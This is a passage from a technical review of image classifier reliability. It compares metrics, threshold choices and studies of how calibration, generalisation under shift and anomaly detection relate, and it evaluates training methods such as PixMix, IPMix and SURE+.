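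In the clinic, precision is 820/865, or 0.95, and recall is 820/950, or 0.86, so F1 is about 0.90. A system that accepts every image has a precision of 880/1,000 and a recall of 880/950, so its F1 is also about 0.90. F1 is almost the same with the clinic's rule as without it, even though the rule prevents 75 of 120 wrong outputs.

This happens because, when F1 is about 0.9, rejecting one right answer lowers it about 1.2 times as much as rejecting one wrong answer raises it. Rejecting 60 right answers therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of rejecting 75 wrong ones. A clinic that considers a wrong diagnosis far worse than an unnecessary referral should not use F1 to choose its thresholds.

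Li, Sha and colleagues tested many anomaly scores in combination with the highest softmax probability. These two examples show the effect of adding a second score, in thousandths of AURC:

| Classifier and added score | Anomalies | Softmax alone | Both scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViM | Near | 203 | 198 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, ViM | Far | 368 | 321 | 13% |
| ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance | Near | 241 | 226 | 6% |
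| ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance | Far | 98 | 77 | 21% |

The gains were much larger on far anomalies. The absolute values for near and far anomalies are not comparable, because the test sets contain different numbers of anomalies. F1 changed very little on the ImageNet tests, where adding Mahalanobis distance raised it from 70.55 to 70.56 on near anomalies and from 79.05 to 79.26 on far ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

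ViM worked well as the anomaly score. When the researchers instead used it to judge whether familiar images had the right label, and used softmax as the anomaly score, DS-F1 on the near CIFAR-100 test fell from 67.5 to 47.3. This is further evidence that detecting a foreign image and detecting a wrong label are different tasks.

The joint measures can also settle which of two models is better when their separate scores conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as anomalies, but it made confidence a worse predictor of errors on familiar images. Ordinary training scored better on both joint measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC. The same group developed a training method, SURE+, to improve these scores.

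### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that adding a second score can never worsen DS-F1 or DS-AURC, but this holds even if the second score is a random number. Whoever calculates DS-F1 can set the threshold on that score so low that it rejects nothing, which leaves F1 unchanged. If another threshold happens to reject a few more errors than correct answers, DS-F1 rises by chance. Both measures use the best thresholds in hindsight, with the correct answers and the anomalies already known, so they measure the best a system could achieve rather than how well it would perform in a clinic.

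To see how much this matters, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. They then applied those thresholds to other CIFAR-100 images, with MNIST's handwritten digits as the anomalies. The anomaly score was ReAct, which limits unusually large values inside the network. These are the F1 scores on the new test:

| Rule | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds in hindsight |
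|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With both scores, F1 was 26.0 instead of a possible 31.9. The combination still had the highest F1, but its lead over softmax alone shrank from 4.7 points to 1.6. Most of the apparent benefit of a second score therefore depended on knowing the anomalies in advance. The test covered only one pair of anomaly sets and one type of network, so the loss could be very different with others.

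Statistical guarantees can make a threshold more dependable as long as the images keep coming from the same source. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. With a threshold on the entropy score, 84.8% of the test images were accepted, and the classifier got 2.1% of those wrong. This error rate was well below 5% because the method allows for chance variation in a small sample and for having considered 315 possible rules.

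That caution makes the 5% guarantee hard to meet with a small sample. By Gogulapati's formula, a rule needs at least 171 accepted images to qualify, even if it makes no errors. With only 250 labelled images, neither the distance score nor the combination of all three scores could qualify.

The guarantee no longer holds when the data shift. Jaeger and colleagues used a similar method to set thresholds on CIFAR-100 with a target risk of 15%. The thresholds worked on familiar test images, but the risk exceeded the target as image corruption became more severe. In the invented clinic, a threshold chosen with the old camera's images would carry no guarantee for the new camera or for unlisted conditions.

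A threshold that transfers badly may be too strict or too loose. In the test with handwritten digits, both thresholds chosen in advance were stricter than the best ones in hindsight, at 0.927 instead of 0.371 for softmax and 0.345 instead of 0.261 for ReAct. Every image that passed the stricter pair would also have passed the looser one, so the stricter pair let through no more wrong answers and lowered F1 by rejecting too many right ones. In a clinic, that mistake would mean extra work for doctors. Thresholds chosen on easy anomalies might instead be too loose for difficult ones, which would put more errors into patients' files.

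## Whether the three properties improve together

If calibration and anomaly rejection always improved with accuracy, a clinic replacing its classifier could run one test instead of three. It is reasonable to hope that they improve together, since a network that has learned more about what diseased retinas look like should classify blurred photographs better and be more likely to flag a disease absent from its training data. But generalisation and anomaly rejection also seem to conflict, because generalisation requires a classifier to ignore changes in appearance, while many anomaly detectors react to exactly those changes.

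### A stop sign in fog

Suppose a car's sign classifier was trained only on clear-weather photographs, and the car approaches a stop sign in thick fog. This is a covariate shift, and a classifier that generalises well will still classify the image as a stop sign. But a detector that measures distance from the training features may score the image as highly anomalous, because no training image was as grey.

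Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a foggy image of a known class. Many leave such images out of the detection test, so the detector's response to fog doesn't affect its score. Others count some changed images as anomalies, as Gutbrod and colleagues did with the CT scans in their brain test. Full-spectrum detection, which the later version of OpenOOD uses, instead counts covariate-shifted images as acceptable. The detector must accept both clear and foggy stop signs and reject only objects outside the classifier's list of classes.

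The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In this invented example, detector A reacts strongly to fog and detector B hardly reacts at all:

| What the AUROC measures | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted objects against clear signs | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unlisted objects against foggy signs | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Full-spectrum: unlisted objects against an equal mix of clear and foggy signs | 0.75 | 0.86 |
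| Foggy signs against clear signs, with fog as the anomaly | 0.94 | 0.57 |

A does better on the first and last comparisons, and B does better on the other two. The full-spectrum figure is the most relevant of the four for a car that has to drive in fog.

Full-spectrum detection counts every accepted foggy sign as a success, even if the classifier then misreads it. If the classifier can read only 60% of the foggy signs, a detector that rejects the other 40% prevents errors but scores lower than one that accepts them all. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each rejection on whether the label would have been wrong. Their approach also makes the conflict look smaller, since the system only needs to accept the foggy signs it can read.

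### Training a network to be unsure

The conflict is sharper when developers change the network itself to make anomalies easier to detect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied methods that show the network additional images from outside its classes during training. The network then learns from two penalties at once:

total loss = classification loss on familiar images + λ × detection loss on training anomalies

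The number λ sets how much the second penalty matters. For detectors that use the highest softmax probability, the detection loss for one image is:

detection loss = −(1/K) × [log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K]

The training loss on anomalies is smallest, at log K, when all K classes get the same probability, so training pushes the network's confidence on anomalies as low as possible. If the network represents a foggy stop sign similarly to those anomalies, training will lower its confidence on the sign too.

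Zhang and colleagues compared six methods of this general kind with a baseline that had no detection training. All six were better than the baseline at detecting anomalies but less accurate on covariate-shifted images, a loss that a buyer who looked only at the detection scores would have missed. Some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the result. In simplified notation:

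shifted loss ≥ C − √2 × √(detection loss − log K) − 2D

The shifted loss is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, on covariate-shifted images. C is a constant, and the detection loss is an average over the test anomalies. As detection training lowers the detection loss towards log K, the square root shrinks towards zero and the lowest possible shifted loss rises.

D measures how much two networks of the same type can disagree on covariate-shifted images while agreeing on anomalies. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the theorem is useful only if D is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that it will be, because anomalies are so diverse that some are bound to resemble familiar or covariate-shifted images.

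That argument is weaker than it sounds, because D depends on averages. If only 5% of the anomalies look like foggy signs, two networks can disagree about every foggy sign and still agree about the other 95% of the anomalies, so D can be as high as 0.95. Such pairs are easier to find when the networks are very flexible. The theorem therefore applies best to near anomalies, and it may rule out very little if most of the anomalies are pictures of cloth or house numbers.

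The theorem also concerns cross-entropy, which can be high even when a network makes no errors. With ten classes, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.91 has a cross-entropy of 0.09. If it gives the right class 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, the cross-entropy rises to 1.66, but the network still picks the right label. The theorem therefore predicts only lower confidence on foggy signs, and the evidence for lower accuracy comes from the experiments.

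Training for the energy score has a similar effect, although it does not require equal probabilities. It lowers the energy score of anomalies, which depends mostly on the largest logit, so each training step tends to lower that logit most and bring the probabilities closer together.

Adding a detector such as a Mahalanobis score to a finished classifier, by contrast, leaves every label unchanged, so accuracy on foggy signs can't fall. The detector may still reject foggy signs that the classifier would have read correctly, but the clinic or carmaker can loosen the threshold or remove the detector. They would have to retrain a network that had learned to give low confidence. Zhang and colleagues present a training method that they say avoids the conflict.

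### A shared bound for accuracy and calibration

A second theoretical result concerns a different pair of properties and is more hopeful. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, derive a single upper limit for both calibration error and classification error on shifted images. For calibration, it is:

shifted calibration error ≤ familiar calibration error + d/σ + Δ + sampling error

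Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest combined error on familiar and shifted images that any one classifier of the chosen type could achieve. σ is the smallest singular value of the features' correlation matrix. It is 1 if the features are uncorrelated and approaches 0 if some of them nearly duplicate others. The same right-hand side also limits the squared classification error plus a term for how decisive the predictions are. The researchers conclude that a network with varied features and good calibration on familiar images should be both more accurate and better calibrated on shifted ones.

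The proof needs several assumptions:

- There are only two classes, and the right label for any given image stays the same after the shift.
- The classifier's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.
- Each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution in familiar and shifted images. Only the combinations change.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional bell curve.

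Fog would probably break the third assumption, because it reduces contrast throughout the image and so changes many features individually.

A bigger problem is that the bound is too large to be informative. The calibration error in the formula is an average squared difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. σ can never exceed 1 either, so d/σ is at least d. With two unrelated features, the term is 2. If their correlation is 0.9, σ falls to 0.1 and the term rises to 20. The bound is therefore always above the largest possible error, as is the version for classification error. Oh and colleagues report that their bounds hold on synthetic data, but as stated they would hold for any classifier.

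Even a tight bound would not prove that the two errors move together, because one can rise while the other falls with both still under the bound. The formula is better read as a suggestion about what to try in training, and its usefulness depends on whether the resulting method works.

In Oh and colleagues' own comparison, accuracy improved while calibration worsened. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and averaged the results over five shifted sets, including sketches and renditions. With each of three existing methods for robust fine-tuning, CLIP was more accurate on the shifted images than it was before tuning or after ordinary fine-tuning, but its ECE was worse than before tuning. The researchers suggest that this happened because the methods were designed only to improve generalisation.

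### Matched comparisons among 326 models

Theory does not settle whether the three properties improve together, so the large comparisons matter more. Hesse and colleagues tested 326 published ImageNet models on nine dimensions: accuracy; resistance to attack, to corruption and to restyled images; calibration; balance between classes; reliance on the object instead of its background; reliance on shape instead of texture; and number of parameters. They left out anomaly detection because the result depends on the detection method as well as the network, and the best method may vary between networks. The study can therefore show whether generalisation and calibration improve together, but not whether anomaly rejection improves with them.

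Its most useful results come from matched sets, which compare similar networks that differ mainly in one respect. In this table, the two middle columns give relative accuracy:

| Change, and number of models on each side | Clean accuracy | Kept on restyled images | Kept on corrupted images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, transformers (16) | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.0046 to 0.0027 |
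| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning (25) | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.0034 to 0.0045 |
| Training on attacked images (11) | 0.82 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.0056 to 0.0068 |
| Modern recipe, 300 passes through the data (19) | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.06 | 0.0044 to 0.0026 |
| Vision-language training (24) | 0.81 to 0.74 | 0.56 to 1.00 | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.0044 to 0.0337 |

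Only the larger training set improved every measure in the table. For convolutional networks, more data also nearly halved calibration error, but relative accuracy on restyled images stayed at 0.60. Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from images without labels, greatly improved accuracy on restyled images. Calibration error was higher with this pretraining, though the difference could be due to chance.

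In the last two rows, the properties move in opposite directions. The modern recipe of strong augmentation, a different way of presenting the labels and long training improved calibration, but the networks lost most of their accuracy on changed images. The figure for corrupted images needs checking. AlexNet keeps about 37% of its accuracy under the same corruptions, and it would be surprising if much better networks kept only 6%. A mistake in preparing the images could cause this.

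Vision-language models showed the opposite pattern. On average they kept all of their accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other restyled images, while the matching ordinary networks kept just over half. Their accuracy on these images was roughly 74%, against 45% for the ordinary networks. They gained nothing on corrupted images, so it would be too broad to say that they generalise better. Exposure to similar pictures during training probably explains some of the gain on restyled images. But Hesse and colleagues point out that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on these images, ahead of other models with similarly large training sets. This suggests that learning from text also helps, although training sets of the same size can contain very different numbers of sketches.

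Calibration error was nearly eight times as high for the vision-language models. Hesse and colleagues measure it as the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of ECE and an adaptive calibration error calculated separately for each of the 1,000 classes. The class-by-class errors are usually tiny, since most classes get almost no probability on most images. A model with an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0005 would have a combined error of about 0.0045. The ratio between two models is therefore informative, but the numbers are not comparable with ECE figures from other studies, where 0.0337 would be very good.

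### Correlations and the QUBA score

Hesse and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the nine dimensions across all 326 models. Most of the desirable properties rose together, with calibration the main exception. Accuracy rose with robustness to restyled images, as expected from the work on accuracy on the line.

The paper contradicts itself on whether calibration improves with accuracy. In one passage and an appendix table, more accurate models had significantly lower calibration error. Another passage lists robustness to restyled images, class balance and shape bias as the only dimensions significantly correlated with calibration error, omitting accuracy. When the two main designs were analysed separately, more accurate convolutional networks tended to be worse calibrated and more accurate transformers better calibrated, but neither trend was statistically significant. The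 safest reading is that any overall relation is weak.

To rank the models, Hesse and colleagues combine the nine dimensions in a score called QUBA, for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy:

QUBA = Σ_i w_i × (s_i − μ_i)/σ_i, divided by Σ_i w_i

Here s_i is the model's score on dimension i, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation across the collection, excluding the top and bottom 10%. A QUBA score of 1 means that, averaged over the dimensions, a model is one standard deviation better than the mean. The signs for calibration error and number of parameters are reversed, because lower is better. Unlike a ranking, the score stays the same when new models are added. Recalculating the means from random samples of 100 models barely changed the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.97.

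By default, the three robustness measures share a weight of 1, object focus and shape bias share another weight of 1, and the other four dimensions have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 6. Calibration and the number of parameters therefore each count for 17% of the score, but the two measures of generalisation together count for only 11%. This helps to explain why one large CLIP model ranked 243rd, below the much older ResNet-50 at 214th. The CLIP model kept 104% of its accuracy on restyled images and ResNet-50 kept 50%, but the CLIP model had five times the calibration error and 17 times as many parameters. A buyer who needs to classify drawings on a large server would want different weights, which the formula allows.

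QUBA can also be sensitive to how researchers measure a single dimension. When Hesse and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks, nearly all ordinary models failed, and the standard deviation for attack robustness fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Models trained to resist attacks were then more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. Although attack robustness has only one-eighteenth of the total weight, it then accounted for most of the leading models' scores, and the top five were all models trained to resist attacks. Their clean accuracy was 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the previous top five.

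### CLIP models on all three properties

Tu and colleagues (2023) covered the property that Hesse and colleagues left out. They compared 51 CLIP models used without further training, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ordinary ImageNet models. An extended version, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), increased the number of CLIP models to 84 without further training and 44 fine-tuned.

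Among CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies, provided they were trained on data from the same source. The main sources were WIT, which was used to train the original CLIP, and LAION, which comes from a public crawl of the web. Each source had its own trend, and at the same accuracy the WIT models detected anomalies better on three of the five anomaly sets. The same pattern appeared in the 2024 version on Bitterwolf and colleagues' NINCO test set. The relation was weaker for ordinary ImageNet models, and no clear one appeared for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet alone.

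Fine-tuning on about 12,000 classes before the usual 1,000 improved anomaly detection but did little for accuracy or calibration. Detection may have improved because the network learned finer distinctions, or because the additional classes exposed it to things that appear in the anomaly tests.

Calibration error, by contrast, could differ widely between models of similar accuracy before any correction. CLIP models trained on the smallest LAION subset, with 80 million images, were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary networks. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images. After this correction, untuned CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, on both familiar and shifted images.

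The 2024 version gives results for 12 CLIP models on all the properties. These are the six that share a larger network design. Accuracy is an average over ImageNet and six shifted sets, AUROC an average over five sets of anomalies:

| Training data | Accuracy | Anomaly AUROC | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
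| CommonPool, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool, filtered | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Across all 12 models, these figures give a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and AUROC. The correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.05 before temperature scaling and −0.54 after it. The last figure is uncertain with only 12 models, but the difference may explain why studies reach different conclusions about calibration. Before scaling, for example, filtering the CommonPool data improved accuracy and detection but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.03 to 0.08. After scaling, the filtered model had a slightly lower ECE than the unfiltered one.

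Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models were poorly calibrated, but they appear to have scored each model's confidence without adjusting it. Fitting a single temperature may remove much of the error. This isn't guaranteed under every shift, as Lehmann and colleagues' cloudy satellite images showed, but many CLIP models already have a large calibration error on clean images, which the fitting can detect.

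The 2023 version of the CLIP study says that fine-tuned models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, while the 2024 version says that calibration error increases. The earlier wording is probably a mistake, because both versions describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which only makes sense if the error increases. Oh and colleagues' results also fit the later version.

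Changing the wording of a model's prompts can improve some of the properties while worsening another. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with sentences about each class, and the standard setup averages over 80 sentence templates. When Tu and colleagues used only "a photo of a" followed by the class name, with the same networks, accuracy generally fell, but calibration and anomaly detection on NINCO improved. The experiment covered five models, so the effect may not be general, but it shows that two published results can differ even when the networks are the same.

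Some fine-tuning methods did better than others. Tu and colleagues tried two that change very little of the model: CoOp, which learns the wording of the prompt, and Tip-Adapter, which adds a small component. Both improved accuracy and detection while keeping calibration about the same. A third, which trained CLIP further on ImageNet in the way it was originally trained, also improved accuracy and detection but made calibration worse. None of the three consistently helped with variation in features such as an object's size or pattern.

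De Jorge and colleagues (2023) compared older and newer segmentation models and found that the newer ones were more robust to shifts but not better overall at estimating their own uncertainty.

### Why the studies disagree

Findings differ partly because studies test different models. Hesse and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier findings that conflicted with their own, including one that training on attacked images improves calibration. They found the same improvement with three older convolutional networks like those in the earlier study, as average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.27 to 0.09. In their broader set of 11 pairs, calibration error rose slightly. Results for longer training also varied with the models tested, with ECE rising in five ResNets but calibration error falling in the set of 19.

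Hesse and colleagues attribute these reversals to the small collections of models in earlier work. That may be right, but the measure also changed, from plain ECE in the reproductions to the combination of ECE and adaptive error in the broader comparisons. A method could lower plain ECE and still raise the combination, so the change of measure could also explain the reversals.

Results for anomaly detection also depend on the detector. Tu and colleagues used the highest softmax probability for ordinary and fine-tuned networks, but for untuned CLIP models they used a score based on how well the image matches the best-fitting class description. Comparisons within either group are therefore fair, but a difference between untuned CLIP and an ordinary network could come from the network or from the score. Training also alters the logits and features that detectors use, and *One Model, Many Behaviors*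 (2026) studies its effects on detection. A training recipe that makes logits smaller or more even could hurt a softmax detector without harming a distance-based one.

The link between accuracy and anomaly detection also depends on the kind of anomaly. A detector can catch a far anomaly, such as a picture of cloth, using differences that have little to do with the known classes. To catch a near anomaly, such as an unlisted animal, it relies on the same detailed features that the classifier uses to tell the listed animals apart. Better features could therefore help with both tasks, but training the network to give low confidence on near anomalies is also most likely to lower its confidence on foggy or blurred images of the known classes. Near anomalies are therefore likely to show either the closest link between accuracy and detection or the sharpest conflict, probably depending on whether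 the developers improved the features or added a penalty for confidence.

A clinic choosing among finished models can use correlations across models to see whether one score predicts another. Corso and colleagues found the properties nearly independent, which suggests that the clinic should measure each one separately. A developer deciding how to train the next model needs matched comparisons, which show that the effect depends on the change. More training data improved both generalisation and calibration in transformers, while training against anomalies improved detection but made several networks worse in noise.

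## Methods meant to improve all three

Developers who want to improve generalisation, calibration and anomaly rejection together can change the training images, change how training adjusts the network, combine several networks, or correct a trained network's confidence. Researchers have reported gains from all four approaches, but few studies measure all three properties, and the size of the gains depends heavily on the test images.

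### PixMix

PixMix changes only the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals, which are patterns that repeat at many scales, and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures generated to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. None of these pictures shows any of the classifier's classes. PixMix uses them to alter each training image in four steps:

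1. With a probability of one half, apply a random standard alteration, such as a rotation.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from 0 to 4.
3. In each round, take either a picture from the collection or a newly altered copy of the original image. Combine it with the current image by adding or multiplying pixel values, using random weights.
4. Train the network to give the result its original label.

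A photograph of a dog with a fractal laid over it keeps the label "dog". About one image in ten is left unaltered. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a fractal adds complex structure, and the network has to classify the image despite it, whereas random noise only makes the image messier.

Mixup, by contrast, blends the labels as well as the images. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a label in the same proportions. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-100, using a type of network called a Wide ResNet.

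| Training | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Calibration error | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100, and lower is better for all except the AUROC. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version, measured on corrupted images. On clean images, PixMix reduced it from 14.6 to 7.0.

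Mixup may improve calibration and worsen anomaly detection for the same reason. Blended labels probably teach the network to be less confident about everything, which corrects overconfidence on corrupted images but also brings its confidence on familiar images closer to its confidence on anomalies. On CIFAR-10, Mixup nearly halved calibration error on corrupted images but raised it from 6.4 to 12.5 on clean ones. It also didn't help under every shift, as calibration error on ImageNet's renditions rose from 19.7 to 44.6.

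PixMix and AugMix both beat standard training on every safety measure Hendrycks and colleagues tested, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This contradicts their description of PixMix as the first method to improve every measure. PixMix's gains were usually larger, however. On ImageNet, it reduced mean corruption error from 78.2 to 65.8 and raised anomaly AUROC from 79.7 to 85.7, while AugMix reached 71.0 and 84.2.

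The fractals and feature visualisations also account for less of the improvement than the method's description suggests. When the researchers mixed each CIFAR-100 image only with altered copies of itself, corruption error was 34.1, calibration error 15.5 and AUROC 86.5. This version achieved about four-fifths of the full method's gain on corruption, two-thirds on calibration and three-quarters on anomalies.

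On ImageNet, PixMix reduced error, measured as a percentage of AlexNet's, from about 79% to 52% for the three kinds of noise, but only from about 83% to 79% for the four kinds of blur. A clinic whose new camera produces blurry images would probably see much less improvement than the average across corruptions.

The anomaly results vary just as widely. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, with PixMix and tested it on seven sets of anomalies:

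| Anomalies | Standard AUROC | PixMix AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of random noise, and artificial blobs (average) | 53.9 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Scenes outside the known classes | 61.5 | 62.3 |

The average over all seven sets rose from 64.2 to 87.6, but 84% of that gain came from the three artificial sets. PixMix made almost no difference to the detection of unlisted scenes, which are the near anomalies for this classifier. The CIFAR-100 average of 89.3 also includes noise and blobs, so it probably overstates how well PixMix would detect an unlisted disease.

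### IPMix and the trouble with stacking methods

Ways of altering images that each help on their own can make a classifier worse when combined, as Huang, Bao and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 in *IPMix*. Mixup alone reduced calibration error on clean images from 14.6 to 10.5. Adding CutMix, which pastes in patches from other images, raised it to 22.7, and adding AugMix as well raised it to 25.6. With all three, classification error was also higher than with standard training, and corruption error was no better. The researchers suggest that the combined alterations distorted the images too much for the network to learn useful features.

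IPMix always keeps the image's original label. It makes several altered versions of the image, some by changing the whole image and some by mixing a fractal into all or part of it, then blends these versions with the original. Arranging the same alterations differently gave almost the same accuracy but raised the calibration error from 3.8 to 13.5.

On ImageNet, IPMix had a mean corruption error of 63.0, compared with 65.4 for PixMix and 78.6 for standard training. Its calibration error on renditions was 7.0, compared with 12.3 for PixMix.

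There is less evidence on anomaly rejection. Huang and colleagues report two results for anomalies, but one is accuracy on ImageNet-A, which measures generalisation because its photographs show known classes. The other is the area under the precision-recall curve on a set of real anomalies. It rose from 16.2 with standard training to 17.3 with PixMix and 18.2 with IPMix.

### A re-test with different results

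Li, Sha and colleagues re-tested PixMix in 2026 and found little benefit. They trained a ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than the original study's Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100. The table shows their results when the highest softmax probability is the only score. With a single score, DS-AURC (the two-threshold version of AURC) is essentially ordinary AURC.

| Measure | Standard | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
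| Accuracy on familiar images | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| AURC on familiar images, in thousandths | 61.6 | 60.0 |
| AUROC, near anomalies | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| AUROC, far anomalies | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| DS-AURC, near anomalies, in thousandths | 202 | 210 |
| DS-AURC, far anomalies, in thousandths | 368 | 374 |

PixMix was slightly worse than standard training on both DS-AURC tests, although the original study had found a gain of 11.6 points in AUROC.

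The choice of anomalies probably explains much of the difference. The re-test used textures, house numbers, handwritten digits and photographs from other collections, but not the artificial noise on which PixMix did well. It also included near anomalies from CIFAR-10, which the original CIFAR-100 test did not. In the scene experiment, PixMix improved average AUROC on the four sets of real images by about 6 points, not 23.

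Architecture is a less convincing explanation. Huang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with PixMix, and corruption error fell from 50.0 to 31.4, as large a gain as with a Wide ResNet. The scene classifier was also a ResNet-18. These results show that a ResNet-18 can benefit from PixMix, but they don't rule out an effect of architecture on anomaly detection in CIFAR-100.

The training settings may matter more. Li, Sha and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, twice as many as in the original study, and used ten times the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In Huang and colleagues' tests, PixMix raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points, but that gain did not appear in the re-test. Strong weight decay might already have provided some of the benefit, although nobody has tested this directly.

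It is unclear why PixMix had a worse DS-AURC with far anomalies, given that it was slightly better at separating them from familiar images and at ranking right answers above wrong ones on familiar images. One possible explanation is that a few more anomalies received very high confidence, because AURC gives heavy weight to errors near the top of the ranking, while AUROC weights every pair of images equally. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, as the far AUROC varied by about one point between training runs.

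On near anomalies, PixMix had a worse DS-AURC than standard training with all nine anomaly scores in the comparison, but on far anomalies it was worse with only four. This suggests that its disadvantage on near anomalies is more dependable. The nine results come from the same few trained networks, so they are not independent.

The re-test gives good reason to doubt that PixMix improves anomaly detection outside the original test sets. It does not undermine PixMix's strongest results, because it included no corrupted images and did not measure calibration error.

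### SURE+

Li, Sha and colleagues' own method, SURE+, is a training recipe with three main components.

**Mixed-image regularisation.** PixMix normally replaces the clean image with an altered one. SURE+ trains on the clean image and also on two altered versions, one from a form of Mixup and one from a form of PixMix:

total loss = loss on clean image + loss on Mixup image + loss on PixMix image

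**Flat-minimum optimisation.** Training searches for internal settings, θ, that give a low loss, L(θ). At a flat minimum, small changes to θ hardly raise the loss, so the network is less likely to depend on accidents of its training data. The method finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step ε that way, and then reduces a weighted combination of the two losses:

γL(θ) + (1 − γ)L(θ + ε)

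The constant γ sets how much the loss at the original settings counts.

**Weight averaging.** Successive training steps move the settings back and forth. SURE+ keeps a running average and uses it for the final classifier:

new average = τ × old average + (1 − τ) × current settings

With τ = 0.999, for example, the average mostly reflects the last few thousand steps. The averaged network also needs new constants to rescale its internal signals, so SURE+ recalculates them with one more pass through the training images.

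The researchers started from an earlier recipe, SURE, and changed one part at a time. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with the softmax score:

| Training recipe | Accuracy | DS-AURC, near | DS-AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.3% | 202 | 368 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199 | 393 |
| Remove a special final layer | 80.4% | 188 | 368 |
| Remove a loss for ranking confidence | 80.7% | 187 | 352 |
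| Change the weight averaging | 80.6% | 185 | 420 |
| Recalculate the rescaling constants | 80.5% | 184 | 356 |
| Change the flat-minimum method | 80.8% | 182 | 368 |
| Add the PixMix loss (SURE+) | 81.7% | 173 | 314 |

Li, Sha and colleagues' conclusion that every component contributes holds for near anomalies, where each step lowered DS-AURC slightly, but not for far ones. On far anomalies, the new weight averaging made DS-AURC much worse until the researchers recalculated the constants, and the change to the flat-minimum method worsened it again. Before the last step, which added the PixMix loss, the recipe did no better on far anomalies than standard training, so that loss accounts for the whole net gain there, even though PixMix alone had not helped.

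One explanation is that PixMix works better when the network also trains on every clean image. Another is that the additional loss gives the network more images to learn from at each step. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations because it changes the parts in sequence instead of removing each one from the finished recipe.

SURE+ also gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning when used to fine-tune DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5%. With the softmax score, DS-AURC fell from 168 to 156 on near anomalies and from 48 to 38 on far ones.

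SURE+ had the lowest DS-AURC on far anomalies with all nine anomaly scores. On near anomalies, the choice of score mattered more than the recipe. SURE+'s lowest DS-AURC there was 145, with ReAct, but PixMix alone reached 140 with Mahalanobis distance. The recipe with the best softmax result may therefore not be the best for a system that uses another detector.

SURE+ processes three versions of each image and calculates the gradient twice per step, so training takes several times as much computation. The finished classifier is a single network and needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one. SURE+ has been tested only for accuracy on familiar images, ranking of errors and anomaly detection. It looks promising for reducing accepted errors, but it has not yet been shown to improve all three properties, because calibration error and accuracy on shifted images were not tested.

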